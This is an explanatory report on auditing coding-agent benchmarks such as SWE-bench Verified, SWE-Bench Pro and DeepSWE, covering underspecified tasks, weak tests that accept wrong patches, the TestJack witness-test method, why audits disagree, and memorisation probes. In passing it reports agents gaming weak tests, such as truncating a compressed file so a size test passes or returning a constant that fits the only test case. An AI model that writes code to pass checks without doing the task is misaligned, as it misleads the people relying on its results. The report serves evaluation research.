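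In a manual review, reviewers fully confirmed 73% of 56 major issues that the tool reported in static mode and at least partly confirmed 91%. Of 25 major issues that trajectory mode found in SWE-bench Verified, they fully confirmed 92% and at least partly confirmed 96%. The tool's reports are therefore a good starting point for human review, but automatically dropping every flagged task would remove some valid ones. There is much less evidence on how many problems the tool misses. The Terminal-Bench comparison covers only 21 issues, and a check on two scientific benchmarks covers another 36.

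Some task problems become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Dan and colleagues ran two audits of SWE-Bench Pro in their final round of checks. In the first, a language model compared each request with its tests and gold patch, and a person reviewed the results. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the second, a language model read failed runs from four combinations of model and harness and judged whether the model or the task was at fault. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed. Engineers then checked all 200 flagged tasks and left 43 unchanged.

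Tasks written specifically for a benchmark can also be underspecified. *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks this way. It counts a requirement as ambiguous if the request does not state it and most models that pass the task ignore it. The official grader has therefore accepted submissions that lack the requirement, and it is unclear whether those submissions are correct. This ambiguity does not show that the grader rejected correct work.

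### Rewriting the request, loosening the test or dropping the task

Adding the missing information to the request is often the simplest repair. Dan and colleagues required each request to state any behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how to implement it. In one task, agents had to write a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When the scanner cannot read an application's name, the hidden test requires "Sample", but agents followed the instructions and their scanners returned "Sample.app". After engineers added to the request that the ".app" ending should be removed, all five systems tested on the repaired task solved it, although no earlier configuration had. The researchers examined 27 tasks with rewritten requests. Every earlier configuration had failed 18 of them, and all frontier systems now solve 15.

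The risk is that the new text reveals part of the solution. In one experiment in *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 20 of the 68 tasks when it received the shared names and their interface details. It solved 49 when it also received descriptions of the required behaviour, which a language model had written from the gold patch. A model acting as judge classified these descriptions, but not the names and interface details, as revealing parts of the solution. The size of the effect is uncertain, because DeepSeek solved only 19 tasks in another experiment that used similar descriptions in a different layout. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes the opposite repair, in which auditors hid implementation hints that had appeared in 56 of a benchmark's 202 requests.

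Rewriting a request also changes what the benchmark measures. Real users often write vague requests, and a benchmark with complete specifications no longer tests how well an agent handles them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* treats solving an original issue and solving a carefully edited specification as different conditions, and recommends that benchmarks report the source and date of each added requirement. Models also have to attempt the rewritten task again, because their old submissions answered a different request.

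When a test depends on a choice that the specification leaves open, *E2E-SWE* (2026) either states the choice or changes the test to accept any reasonable one. Changing the test leaves the request as it was. In an example from *Longtail-SWE*, a program had to accept a description in a certain text format. The tests checked this correctly, but they also required the program to convert descriptions from another format, which nobody had requested. The repair changed only the tests, so the benchmark's developers could grade the same submission from Claude Opus 5.5 with both versions and attribute any difference in the verdict to the tests, without running a model again.

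Loosening a test takes care because the test must accept designs its author did not think of and still reject wrong ones. Dan and colleagues did not allow engineers to change tests to fit a request, arguing that weaker tests change what the benchmark measures. They dropped most of the tasks that they could have repaired only by changing the tests. They also dropped tasks whose tests depend on the developers' particular choices in the gold patch, since explaining those choices in the request would have given the solution away.

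Dropping a task takes the least work and cannot introduce a new error. Dan and colleagues dropped 89 of the 731 tasks, or 12%. A smaller benchmark is worse at distinguishing between systems with similar scores, and removing many tasks can change the kinds of work it covers. This repair also depends entirely on finding the faulty tasks, and the 82 that the February audit found had all passed the human screening that created SWE-bench Verified.

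## Finding wrong solutions that the grader accepts

Wrong submissions can pass when the tests leave out some inputs, and clearer requests and fewer faulty tasks don't prevent this. For example, the DeepSWE task `abs-stepped-slices` extends a small programming language so that programmers can overwrite every second element of a list, or work through it backwards with a negative step. The official tests only take the new values from a separate list, as in `a[::-2] = [50, 30, 10]`. They omit `a[::-1] = a`, which should reverse the list using its own values.

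*TestJack* describes a submission that passed these tests although it copies values one by one directly into the original list. If a is [1, 2, 3], the code first writes 1 into the last position. This overwrites the 3 before the code has copied it, so the result is [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. The official tests run the faulty line, but never with an input that exposes the fault. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, call this a semantic blind spot, as distinct from a coverage gap, where the tests never run the affected code.

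Some submissions exploit a weak test instead of overlooking a case. In another DeepSWE task, a test checks that one compressed file is smaller than another. One agent's code cuts bytes off the end of a compressed file that is too large, so the test passes but nobody can decompress the result.

Tests were accepting wrong patches before coding agents existed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which people inspected 84 automatically generated repairs that had passed their tests and judged only 11 correct.

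### Strengthening the tests in advance

One remedy, called static strengthening, is to add tests to each task once and grade every submission with the larger suite. The tests are static because they do not depend on the submission being graded.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read each issue, the code and the existing tests, then choose where new tests belonged and write them. They ran the new tests on the gold patch and on agents' passing patches, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests, and the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks. UTBoost needs at least one passing patch per task to compare with the gold patch, so it is not purely static.

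Besides having weak tests, SWE-bench misread some test results. Its grader reads them from a text log, and it misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it treated "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting the log reader exposed 79 wrongly passed patches in SWE-bench Verified, almost as many as the new tests did.

SWE-ABS needs no submissions. In its first stage, GPT-5 writes tests from the issue, the gold patch and the official tests, then loosens any that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. The method also finds the lines of code that affect the patched lines or depend on them, and adds tests for any that no test runs.

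The second stage creates faulty versions of the gold patch that still pass the official tests, to find errors those tests miss. In the Astropy task, for example, the marker for a missing value should work in any mix of upper and lower case. One faulty version accepts "NO" and "no" but rejects "No", and passes because the official tests use only the first two spellings. A majority vote of three language-model judgements determines whether each version behaves differently from the gold patch. GPT-5 then writes tests to reject the faulty versions that remain, and loosens tests that reject versions equivalent to the gold patch.

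Yu, Cao and colleagues used new tests to regrade 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), spread over 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agents' ranking changed. Much of the effect came from asking for more tests. The first batch alone lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points, compared with 14.6 for the complete method.

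Tests that come from a gold patch can also reject correct work. In pytest-7205, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed certain binary data. The developers' fix also shortens the displayed text to 42 characters, which the issue never asked for, and an added test enforced that limit. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and corrected the 53 that had tests of this kind. They report this as an error rate of 10.6%, but 53 is about a fifth of the number of tasks the method strengthened. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

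Even the paper's main example of a weak test is open to dispute. In django-10973, the issue asks Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. The gold patch first converts the password to text. An added test uses a number as the password, and the paper counts 25 passing patches as wrong because they do not convert it. But the issue, as the paper summarises it, does not mention numeric passwords, so the requirement to convert them seems to come from the gold patch.

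Weak tests also occur outside benchmarks built from pull requests. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) applies a similar idea to AtCoder, a competitive programming site. Coding agents received only a problem statement and one correct solution, and wrote tests to break other solutions. One agent's tests exposed faulty programs that the site's official tests had accepted.

### Comparing each passing submission with the gold patch

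Anyone who strengthens a grader before seeing submissions has to anticipate how agents will go wrong. They can instead look for faults in each submission that passed. This takes more work, but the checks can target what that submission's code does.

Wang, Pradel and Liu first checked 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. When the researchers ran all of the project's tests instead, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something. This check requires no new tests, but existing tests that concern only code style have to be left out.

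PatchDiff compares each passing patch with the gold patch. It finds functions that lead to the changed code and prompts a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. To exclude flaky tests, it runs each candidate test 20 times with both patches. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the gold patch.

A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch is not necessarily wrong. The researchers examined 77 such patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not say which behaviour was right. In one of these, saving a chart to a file had caused a crash. Both patches prevent the crash, but a chart reloaded with the agent's version has lost its link to the drawing surface, while the gold patch keeps it available. The issue does not say whether this difference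 matters.

The paper estimates that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, based on the 22 clear cases and the failures on existing tests. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the requests, and more tests of the same kind would not remove it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends recording differences in behaviour, judgements that a patch is wrong, and cases nobody could decide separately.

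### The conditions for a witness test

TestJack tries to automate the judgement that PatchDiff left to people. It refutes a passing submission only if it finds a *witness test*, which demonstrates that the submission violates the request. Let P be the request, R the repository, G the gold patch and s the submission. R[G] and R[s] are the repository with the gold patch and with the submission applied. Q(P) is the set of requirements that the request states, together with those that follow from it and the project's documented behaviour. A test t is a witness against s if:

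- t checks some requirement q ∈ Q(P),
- t(R[G]) = pass, and
- t(R[s]) = fail.

The first two conditions matter because tests written from the request alone and tests written from the gold patch alone mislead in different ways. A model that sees only the request may misread it and write a test for the wrong result, so when a submission fails, either the submission or the test could be wrong. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when 19 models write whole graders from the instructions and environment. Depending on the model, the graders rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. Many graders required a particular format or method when the task allowed others. Running each test on the gold patch catches many such errors, because the gold patch will usually fail a test that checks for the wrong result.

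A test based only on the gold patch has the opposite problem and may enforce a choice that nobody asked for, like the 42-character limit in pytest-7205. *TestJack* expresses this as a nesting of behaviours:

B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

B(T₀) is the behaviour that the official tests check, B(P) is the behaviour that the request requires, and B(G) is the behaviour of the gold patch. The grader misses faults that are inside B(P) but outside B(T₀). Comparing a submission with the gold patch also shows differences outside B(P), where the submission is free to differ.

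Generated tests often fail validation. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) discarded 65 of its 105 generated tests after checking them. Unchecked results can also exaggerate the effect of weak tests. The study first flagged 14 tasks, and models' pass rate on these was 14.1 percentage points higher than on the others. Removing three mistaken flags reduced the gap to 7.6 points.

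### One TestJack audit from request to verdict

Two AI agents carry out the audit. One finds faults and writes tests, and the other reviews the tests. A SWE-Bench Pro task illustrates the steps. The request was to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of all the image files belonging to each album.

1. The audit agent sets up three copies of the repository, one with the submission, one with the gold patch and one with neither. An official test that already passes on the unpatched copy provides no evidence that the submission works.
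2. It divides the request into separate requirements and records whether the official tests cover each one and whether the submission implements it. One requirement is a new database column for the image paths. The official tests check only that a scan of the music folder finds the file cover.jpg.
3. It searches the submission for likely faults, including code that the official tests never run and answers written directly into the program. The submission added the image paths to the program's own album record, but did not include the migration, the script that adds the column to the database.
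4. It writes a test for each suspected fault and runs it on both patched copies. The Navidrome test applies the project's migrations to a temporary database and looks for the column. It passes with the gold patch and fails with the submission. The agent gets up to three rounds of writing and checking tests for each trial.
5. The reviewer agent compares the test with the request, which it treats as the only authority on what the code should do. It rejects tests that demand unrequested behaviour, such as a particular internal function. The request states outright that the database needs the column, so this test is valid and TestJack refutes the submission.

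Some of Navidrome's existing tests also fail on this submission, with the error "no such column: image_files". The benchmark does not run these tests, the same omission Wang, Pradel and Liu found in SWE-bench Verified.

### One in three passing trials refuted

TestJack audited 4,487 passing trials from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using GPT-5.5 as the auditor. It refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%.

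| Benchmark | Passing trials | Refuted | Share refuted | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

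The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounts for 63% of the passing trials and 80% of the refutations, so it is not an estimate for coding benchmarks in general. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from 28 passing trials on only two tasks, because the study excluded tasks that need a GPU or take extremely long.

The high rate for DeepSWE, which other auditors dispute, is surprising for a benchmark with hand-written graders. But the rates are not a ranking of the benchmarks by test quality. All the SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro trials come from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in one harness, while the DeepSWE trials come from several models and harnesses. The tasks also differ in size. A single violated requirement refutes a submission, so a submission has many more chances to fail on a request with 30 requirements than on a small repair. A refuted submission may still do most of what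 the user wanted.

### Reusing tests to cut the cost

Auditing every passing trial separately is expensive. The reported costs for DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon imply about $26,000 for 2,931 trials, or roughly $9 each. A cheaper variant of TestJack reuses tests across all submissions to the same task. An agent first compares the request with the official tests and writes new tests for requirements those tests miss. The variant then audits a randomly chosen submission in full and runs any resulting witness tests on the remaining submissions. It repeats this step for up to three audits per task.

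In one DeepSWE task, agents had to add a cookie store to HTTPX, a Python library for web requests, and solutions from 42 trials passed the official tests. The initial comparison produced nine more tests, two of which showed that 11 of these solutions were wrong. One of the two used the store for a single request, whereas the official tests had only attached it to a whole client. Three full audits then produced another four tests, which showed that 13 more solutions were wrong. One of these sent secure cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections, although the task instructions allowed them only over HTTPS. An auditor would probably not think to test for this before seeing the code.

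On the three benchmarks where the study tried it, the cheaper variant cost $4,037, or 15.4% of the full audit's cost. It refuted 72.4% of the trials that the full audit had refuted (its recall). The variant refuted 1,863 trials in total, but the full audit had refuted only 49.2% of them (the variant's precision) and had not refuted the other 950 or so.

These percentages measure agreement between two versions of the same method, not accuracy. Some of the 950 may be real faults that the full audit missed, since it searches each submission for only a few rounds, but others are probably mistakes. *TestJack* attributes most of the disagreement to unclear requests, and the reviewer does not reconsider a shared test each time that test rejects another submission. The cheaper variant is therefore better for choosing trials to inspect closely than for correcting a published score.

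On these three benchmarks, SWE-ABS found 9.9% of the refutations from TestJack's full audit, with a precision of 50.4%. TestJack found 13.4% using only the tests from the initial comparison. These results are good evidence that tests written in advance miss many of the faults an auditor finds after seeing the code. They do not establish that TestJack is seven times better at finding wrong submissions, because TestJack's own verdicts serve as the answer key.

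### Refutations that may be mistaken

The method assumes that the gold patch is right. If the gold patch lacks a required behaviour, a valid test for that behaviour fails on the patch, so TestJack discards the test and misses every submission with the same omission. If the gold patch does something wrong, a test that requires the wrong result passes the gold-patch check, and only the reviewer can reject it. For example, a test based on the reference with the undefined scale factor, which Liu and colleagues found in a currency task, could have refuted submissions that followed the specification.

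Unstated requirements cause more difficulty. In a DeepSWE task about monitoring websites, a site counts as recovered after a set number of successful checks, and the program reports the recovery along with a counter. When two checks were required, all seven audited submissions reported a count of 2. The gold patch resets the counter before reporting, so it reports 0. Both behaviours are reasonable, and the request does not specify which one is required.

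TestJack does not refute a submission over an unstated requirement that most passing models do not meet, so it does not refute the seven monitoring submissions on this ground. The same majority rule also identified DeepSWE's underspecified tasks.

The rule is sensible, but it can miss wrong solutions and reject reasonable ones. Models may all skip a clear requirement because their training rewarded them only for behaviour that tests check. Most models may also adopt the same unstated convention, and the rule then marks as wrong the minority of solutions based on a different reading of the request. The result depends on which models take part, and only one model did on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

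Even a stated requirement can be ambiguous. A task from the website Open Library asks for a count of notes that could not be moved because of conflicts. One submission returned 1 whenever there was a conflict, however many notes were affected. This looks like an attempt to pass the official test, which contains a single conflict, but the example in the request also includes the phrase "one failure". *TestJack* acknowledges that the constant alone does not prove deliberate gaming, and uses other tests to show that the submission mishandles notes that could have been moved.

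A language model judges whether a test follows from the request, and the study does not report how often human experts agree with the full audit's refutations. The 51 undecided patches in the PatchDiff study suggest that experts would often find this judgement hard, although TestJack avoids some of these cases by testing only what it classes as required. Anyone who wants to correct a benchmark's scores should have people review a random sample of the refutations and allow them to leave cases undecided.

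The 2,942 trials that TestJack did not refute are not necessarily correct. In an example from *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a generated test for django-12308 failed on the original code and passed on both the gold patch and an agent's patch. The generated test covered only part of the required behaviour, and the official tests rejected the agent's patch. A submission that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes may still have errors in behaviour the test doesn't cover.

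## Why audits of the same benchmark disagree, and what an audit should report

When the start-up Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026, it reported that the benchmark's graders accept wrong solutions 0.3% of the time, according to VentureBeat. *TestJack* later refuted 43.5% of the passing trials on the same benchmark. Both audits used language models to decide which submissions were wrong, but they differed in almost everything else.

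Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from DeepSWE and another 30 from SWE-Bench Pro. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, for 900 trials per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem.

| | DeepSWE | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| Correct solutions rejected | 1.1% | 24% |

Datacurve has a commercial interest in this comparison because it makes one of the two benchmarks. But it published its tasks, evaluation software and records of the agents' attempts, so others can check the result.

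### Error rates and shares of all trials

VentureBeat describes the SWE-Bench Pro figures in two incompatible ways. It says that the graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, which sounds as if the first figure is a share of all wrong solutions and the second a share of all correct ones. But it also says that the graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of trials, and the two figures add up to a third only if both are shares of all trials.

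Suppose that 50 of 100 trials are correct and 50 are wrong, and round 8.5% down to 8% to keep whole numbers.

| | If 24% and 8% are shares of all trials | If they are error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions rejected | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 32 | 16 |
| Trials that pass | 34 | 42 |
| Share of passing trials that are wrong | 24% | 10% |

If the figures are error rates, the overall share of wrong verdicts is a weighted average of the two rates, so it cannot exceed 24%. If a third of the verdicts were wrong, the figures must be shares of all trials, and the error rates are higher than the figures. In this example, the grader would reject 24 of the 50 correct solutions, or 48%.

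The last row of the table uses *TestJack*'s denominator, the passing trials. *TestJack*'s 1,240 refutations on DeepSWE are 43.5% of the 2,848 passing trials but 19.9% of all 6,236 trials. If every refutation is right and every trial the graders failed was wrong, the graders accepted 1,240 of 4,628 wrong solutions, an error rate of 26.8%. Whichever of these rates Datacurve's 0.3% is, *TestJack*'s matching figure is more than 60 times as high.

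### What else separates the two DeepSWE audits

The small sample of tasks is not enough to explain the gap. Even if all the refuted trials came from a fifth of the tasks, the share in a random sample of 30 tasks would typically differ from the benchmark-wide share by only about six percentage points. The choice of models probably matters more. *TestJack* used only trials from leading models, which passed 45.7% of the time, whereas scores on Datacurve's first leaderboard ranged from zero to 70%. A model that passes no trials has no false acceptances, so including weak models lowers the share of false acceptances among all trials. This might halve the share, which is too little to explain a 60-fold difference.

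The benchmark version explains little of the disagreement, because *TestJack* used a copy of version 1.0 from 1 June, a few days after the release. Neither audit covers version 1.1. According to Datacurve's documentation, the grader in that version runs in a clean container separate from the agent's.

The judges had different tasks. Datacurve's assessed whether a patch solved the problem, while TestJack's searched each passing patch for faults. Searching for faults will turn up more of them, including small ones. TestJack also ignores failed trials, so it can lower a score but never raise it.

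The standard of correctness an audit uses can change the verdict on every submission to a task. One DeepSWE task asks for a flag called `is_following_end` on a scrolling log in Textual, a Python library for text-based interfaces. The request leaves unclear whether the flag should be true whenever the newest entry is in view, or only when automatic scrolling is also on. The gold patch uses the second meaning, and all 30 audited submissions use the first. All 30 are therefore wrong on this point by the standard of the gold patch but not by that of the request, and TestJack does not refute them for it.

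A false acceptance rate of 0.3% is almost certainly too low for the trials that *TestJack* examined. Even as a share of all 6,236 trials, it would allow only about 19 false acceptances. In the HTTPX task alone, nine passing submissions crash when a programmer gives the new cookie store to a single request, although the instructions require this to work.

The figure of 43.5% is not reliable either. On the same 2,848 passing trials, TestJack's cheaper variant refuted 1,822, or 64.0%, but the two versions both refuted only about 900 trials. The share of wrong passes is therefore 76% if a refutation by either version is enough, and 32% if both must refute the trial. The true figure could even be below 32%, since both versions can wrongly refute the same trial.

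The two auditors are much closer on SWE-Bench Pro. TestJack's 219 refutations are 15.0% of all 1,462 trials, less than twice Datacurve's 8.5%. A stricter judge would probably raise the figures for both benchmarks, so something about DeepSWE must add to the disagreement. Task size is a likely factor, since DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average. Datacurve's judge may also share assumptions with the people who wrote Datacurve's tests, though there is no direct evidence. The auditors also disagree on which benchmark has the more lenient graders.

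### Strict tests or lenient tests

Audits of SWE-Bench Pro also disagree about which kind of fault is most common. OpenAI listed overly strict tests first among the problems it found. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose main defect was an unstated requirement and 34 whose main defect was insufficient tests. An independent auditor who examined 100 random tasks in February 2026 found that lenient tests were the most common fault. In one of these tasks, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests supply an email address, so they would not catch code that still requires one.

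Much of this difference comes from where each auditor looked. OpenAI's automated filter examined models' attempts and failures, and unfair tests show up in failed attempts. The independent auditor began by looking for tests that checked too little. In an earlier audit of Terminal-Bench 2, this auditor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate from 1 to 5 how well each task's tests covered its instructions, and added a search for overly strict tests only when auditing SWE-Bench Pro. Another outside auditor, who reviewed the whole benchmark, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

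These findings can all be true, because the same task can have a test that requires an unstated function name and lack tests for half of the feature. How auditors count such a task affects the totals. Dan and colleagues assigned each task to a single category, according to the main edit it needed. OpenAI's engineers could give a task several labels, and often did.

The audit of 100 tasks also found that many requests prescribe implementation details that no test checks, so an agent can ignore them and still pass. An auditor who requires submissions to follow the whole request will count that as a false acceptance, but one who only checks whether the feature works will not. This may explain some of TestJack's refutations on SWE-Bench Pro.

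The number of faulty tasks depends on what counts as a fault. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%, which is about twice OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks. For 223 of those 480, the only task-specific change was to grading files, for example to run one package's tests instead of the whole repository's. Excluding those 223 leaves 257 tasks, or 35%, which is close to the 34.1% that OpenAI's engineers judged broken. Nobody can check whether they are the same tasks, because OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks.

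### How far auditors agree

Engineers and agents reviewed the same flagged tasks for OpenAI, and they agreed fairly well that tasks were broken but less well on why. The categories they chose overlapped in 74% of cases. This figure is not corrected for chance, and reviewers who can choose several categories will sometimes match by luck.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of agent training tasks structured like SWE-bench, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each judged 1,854 patches that had passed the tests, without seeing the tests or the gold patch. All the patches came from a small 9-billion-parameter model, so the shares below are weak evidence about frontier models.

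| Rule for calling a passing patch wrong | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model calls it wrong | 1,137 | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol calls it wrong | 1,088 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 calls it wrong | 705 | 38% |
| Both models call it wrong | 656 | 35% |
| Both do, and a script demonstrates the fault | 484 | 26% |

An audit of these patches could therefore report any figure from 26% to 61% from the same observations. The models' agreement had a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The strictest rule is also incomplete because it requires a script that gives the same output on the original code and the gold patch but a different one on the patch under review. Such a script can show that a patch broke something, but not that it left part of the issue unfixed.

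The models agreed much better (kappa 0.80) on which tasks have a test that might reject correct work. This question is probably easier, because an auditor can often answer it by looking for a name or a value in the issue. Even so, the models' first judgements were unreliable in difficult cases. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed a patch the other had written to demonstrate the problem. The two then debated and cleared 171 of these tasks.

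Two of the researchers also labelled 105 items without knowing the audit's verdicts. Their kappa was 0.89 on whether a test demands something left open and 0.86 on whether a patch is correct. The patches they saw were 15 that the audit had confirmed as wrong and 15 that it had labelled correct, with no disputed ones. As co-authors, they had probably also discussed the definitions at length, so these figures don't show that people agree far better than models do. Of the 15 patches the audit had confirmed as wrong, one researcher judged only 10 to be wrong and the other only 12.

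Expert reviewers reject many automated findings too. During the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks, and 26 of those flags claimed that the request gave away the solution. The independent auditor of Terminal-Bench 2 reviewed the 15 tasks that Claude had rated 3 or lower, found two fine, and lacked the expertise to judge another three. Few audits report such undecided cases, and counting them as either sound or broken changes the result.

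### Mistakes in the auditor's own setup

*Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) reports running every gold patch through its own grader a few days after the benchmark appeared, and all 113 failed. Kim suspected a shared cause, since 113 separate defects were very unlikely, and found that the machine lacked a Docker plugin the grading software needs. After Kim fixed this, four gold patches still failed, even when run alone. The cause could be a faulty task, a test that fails at random, or a change in the environment since release. Kim therefore claimed only that nobody should trust these four tasks until the maintainers have found the cause.

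An auditor can also mistakenly give the agent access to the hidden tests. The agent can then write code to fit them, so its solve rate is not a reliable measure of the benchmark's difficulty. Datacurve's documentation specifies that the grader adds DeepSWE's hidden tests only when it grades a submission, but one outside audit of DeepSWE retracted its findings on how often agents solve the tasks because the agent had seen the tests. This mistake does not affect checks that need no agent, such as grading the gold patches.

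### What to publish, and what it costs

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if auditors published a few more details.

| What to publish | What readers could then check |
|---|---|
| The exact version, the environment and the control results | Whether two audits graded the same thing, and whether the setup worked |
| How the auditor chose tasks, models and trials | Whether a finding applies to the whole benchmark |
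| Counts of correct and wrong solutions among both passes and failures, with undecided cases separate | Whether a percentage is an error rate, a share of all trials or a share of passes |
| The judge's instructions and the standard of correctness | Whether a submission is wrong for breaking a stated requirement, an implied one, or only for differing from the gold patch |
| The verdict and evidence for every task or trial | Whether two audits object to the same items |
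| Expert review of a random sample that includes disputed cases | How often the judge is wrong |

*TestJack* records the exact version of each benchmark and backs its refutations with tests that others can run. Zhang, Xu and colleagues come closest to reporting the full list. They released both models' verdicts for each task, the patches that demonstrate the errors, the results of running those patches, and the reasons for every removal. They also keep numbered versions of the records so they can correct a verdict when someone disputes it.

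*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a score for both.

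Ganhotra mainly argues that the people who rely on benchmark scores rarely see the audits. A manager might reorganise a team around a vendor's claim of 70% on SWE-bench Verified without learning that some tasks were graded against hidden requirements, or that OpenAI has since abandoned the benchmark. Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its Expert-SWE test, but disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how the company checked it.

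More thorough audits take more time and money. Kim's check of the gold patches took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. Zhang, Xu and colleagues spent at least $1.30 per task on language models, not counting some of the agents' work. At that rate, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks would cost at least $950. Human review is slower, and the engineers who checked the flags on 200 of those tasks needed about two hours per task. A record of faulty tasks remains useful when new models appear, but auditors have to repeat an audit of individual submissions for each new model.

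Publishing evidence about a faulty test can also reveal the task, which is a problem for private benchmarks. Their makers could let an outside auditor inspect everything and publish only the counts and the method. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, but they would know what the percentages mean. Secrecy matters less for public benchmarks, since their tasks and solutions are usually available already. A list of faulty tasks does let a company report only the subset that makes its model look better, which is a good reason to require Ganhotra's pair of scores.

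## Checking whether the agent remembered or looked up the answer

Many benchmark tasks come from faults that developers fixed in public, so a grader can correctly pass a patch that the agent did not work out itself. The model may have seen the fix during training, which is usually called contamination. The agent may also find the fix during the trial, on the web or in files left in the task's environment, which the US standards institute NIST calls "solution contamination". A record of the trial usually shows whether the agent looked up the fix, but seldom shows whether the model remembered it. Cutting off the network prevents web lookups but doesn't stop the model from using a fix it remembers.

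### Questioning a model about the tasks

When OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it tested whether a model remembered the tasks by having GPT-5 question it. GPT-5 was given each task's ID, request, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details of the task. It could reword its questions, change the other model's standing instructions or write the opening words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared, from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 adapted its approach. Because GPT-5 had the answer and might give it away, a second judge checked the cases rated "strong" for leaks. OpenAI also reviewed the published examples by hand.

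The company questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. Each reproduced details of some requests or fixes, but some of the published examples are more convincing than others.

- Gemini 3 Flash had the least help. From the ID of a Django task about usernames, it produced details of the request and the fix word for word, including the correct line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about avoiding a database query when a username is missing. It named the right class and method and wrote the new condition exactly, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention.
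- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method in an Astropy task and quoted a comment and the code below it. However, the fix deleted those lines, so they were already in Astropy's public code. The model could have learned them without seeing the fix.

These examples are good evidence that models remember some of the benchmark, but they don't show how much memory raises scores. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, and a model that can recite a fix when questioned may not use it in a trial. Having seen a fix may also help a model that cannot recite it. OpenAI compares contamination to students seeing an exam in advance, who may do better even if they cannot repeat the answers.

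The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

### Memory and unstated names

Remembering the answer helps little when the request is complete and the model could do the work anyway. It helps most when a hidden test requires a name that the request leaves out, because the model cannot reliably work out that name from programming skill alone.

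In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the request does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that a parameter with this name might have been added in Django 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI concluded that the model had learned information from Django's release notes. Removing copies of the benchmark from the training data would not have removed that information.

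Contamination does more harm when tests require a specific name that the task doesn't give. Such tests reject a sound solution if the model guesses the wrong name, but accept it if the model remembers the right one. Models can guess some names correctly, but if two models do equally well on fair tasks and one passes many more of these unfair ones, memory is a likely reason.

### Task age and solve rate

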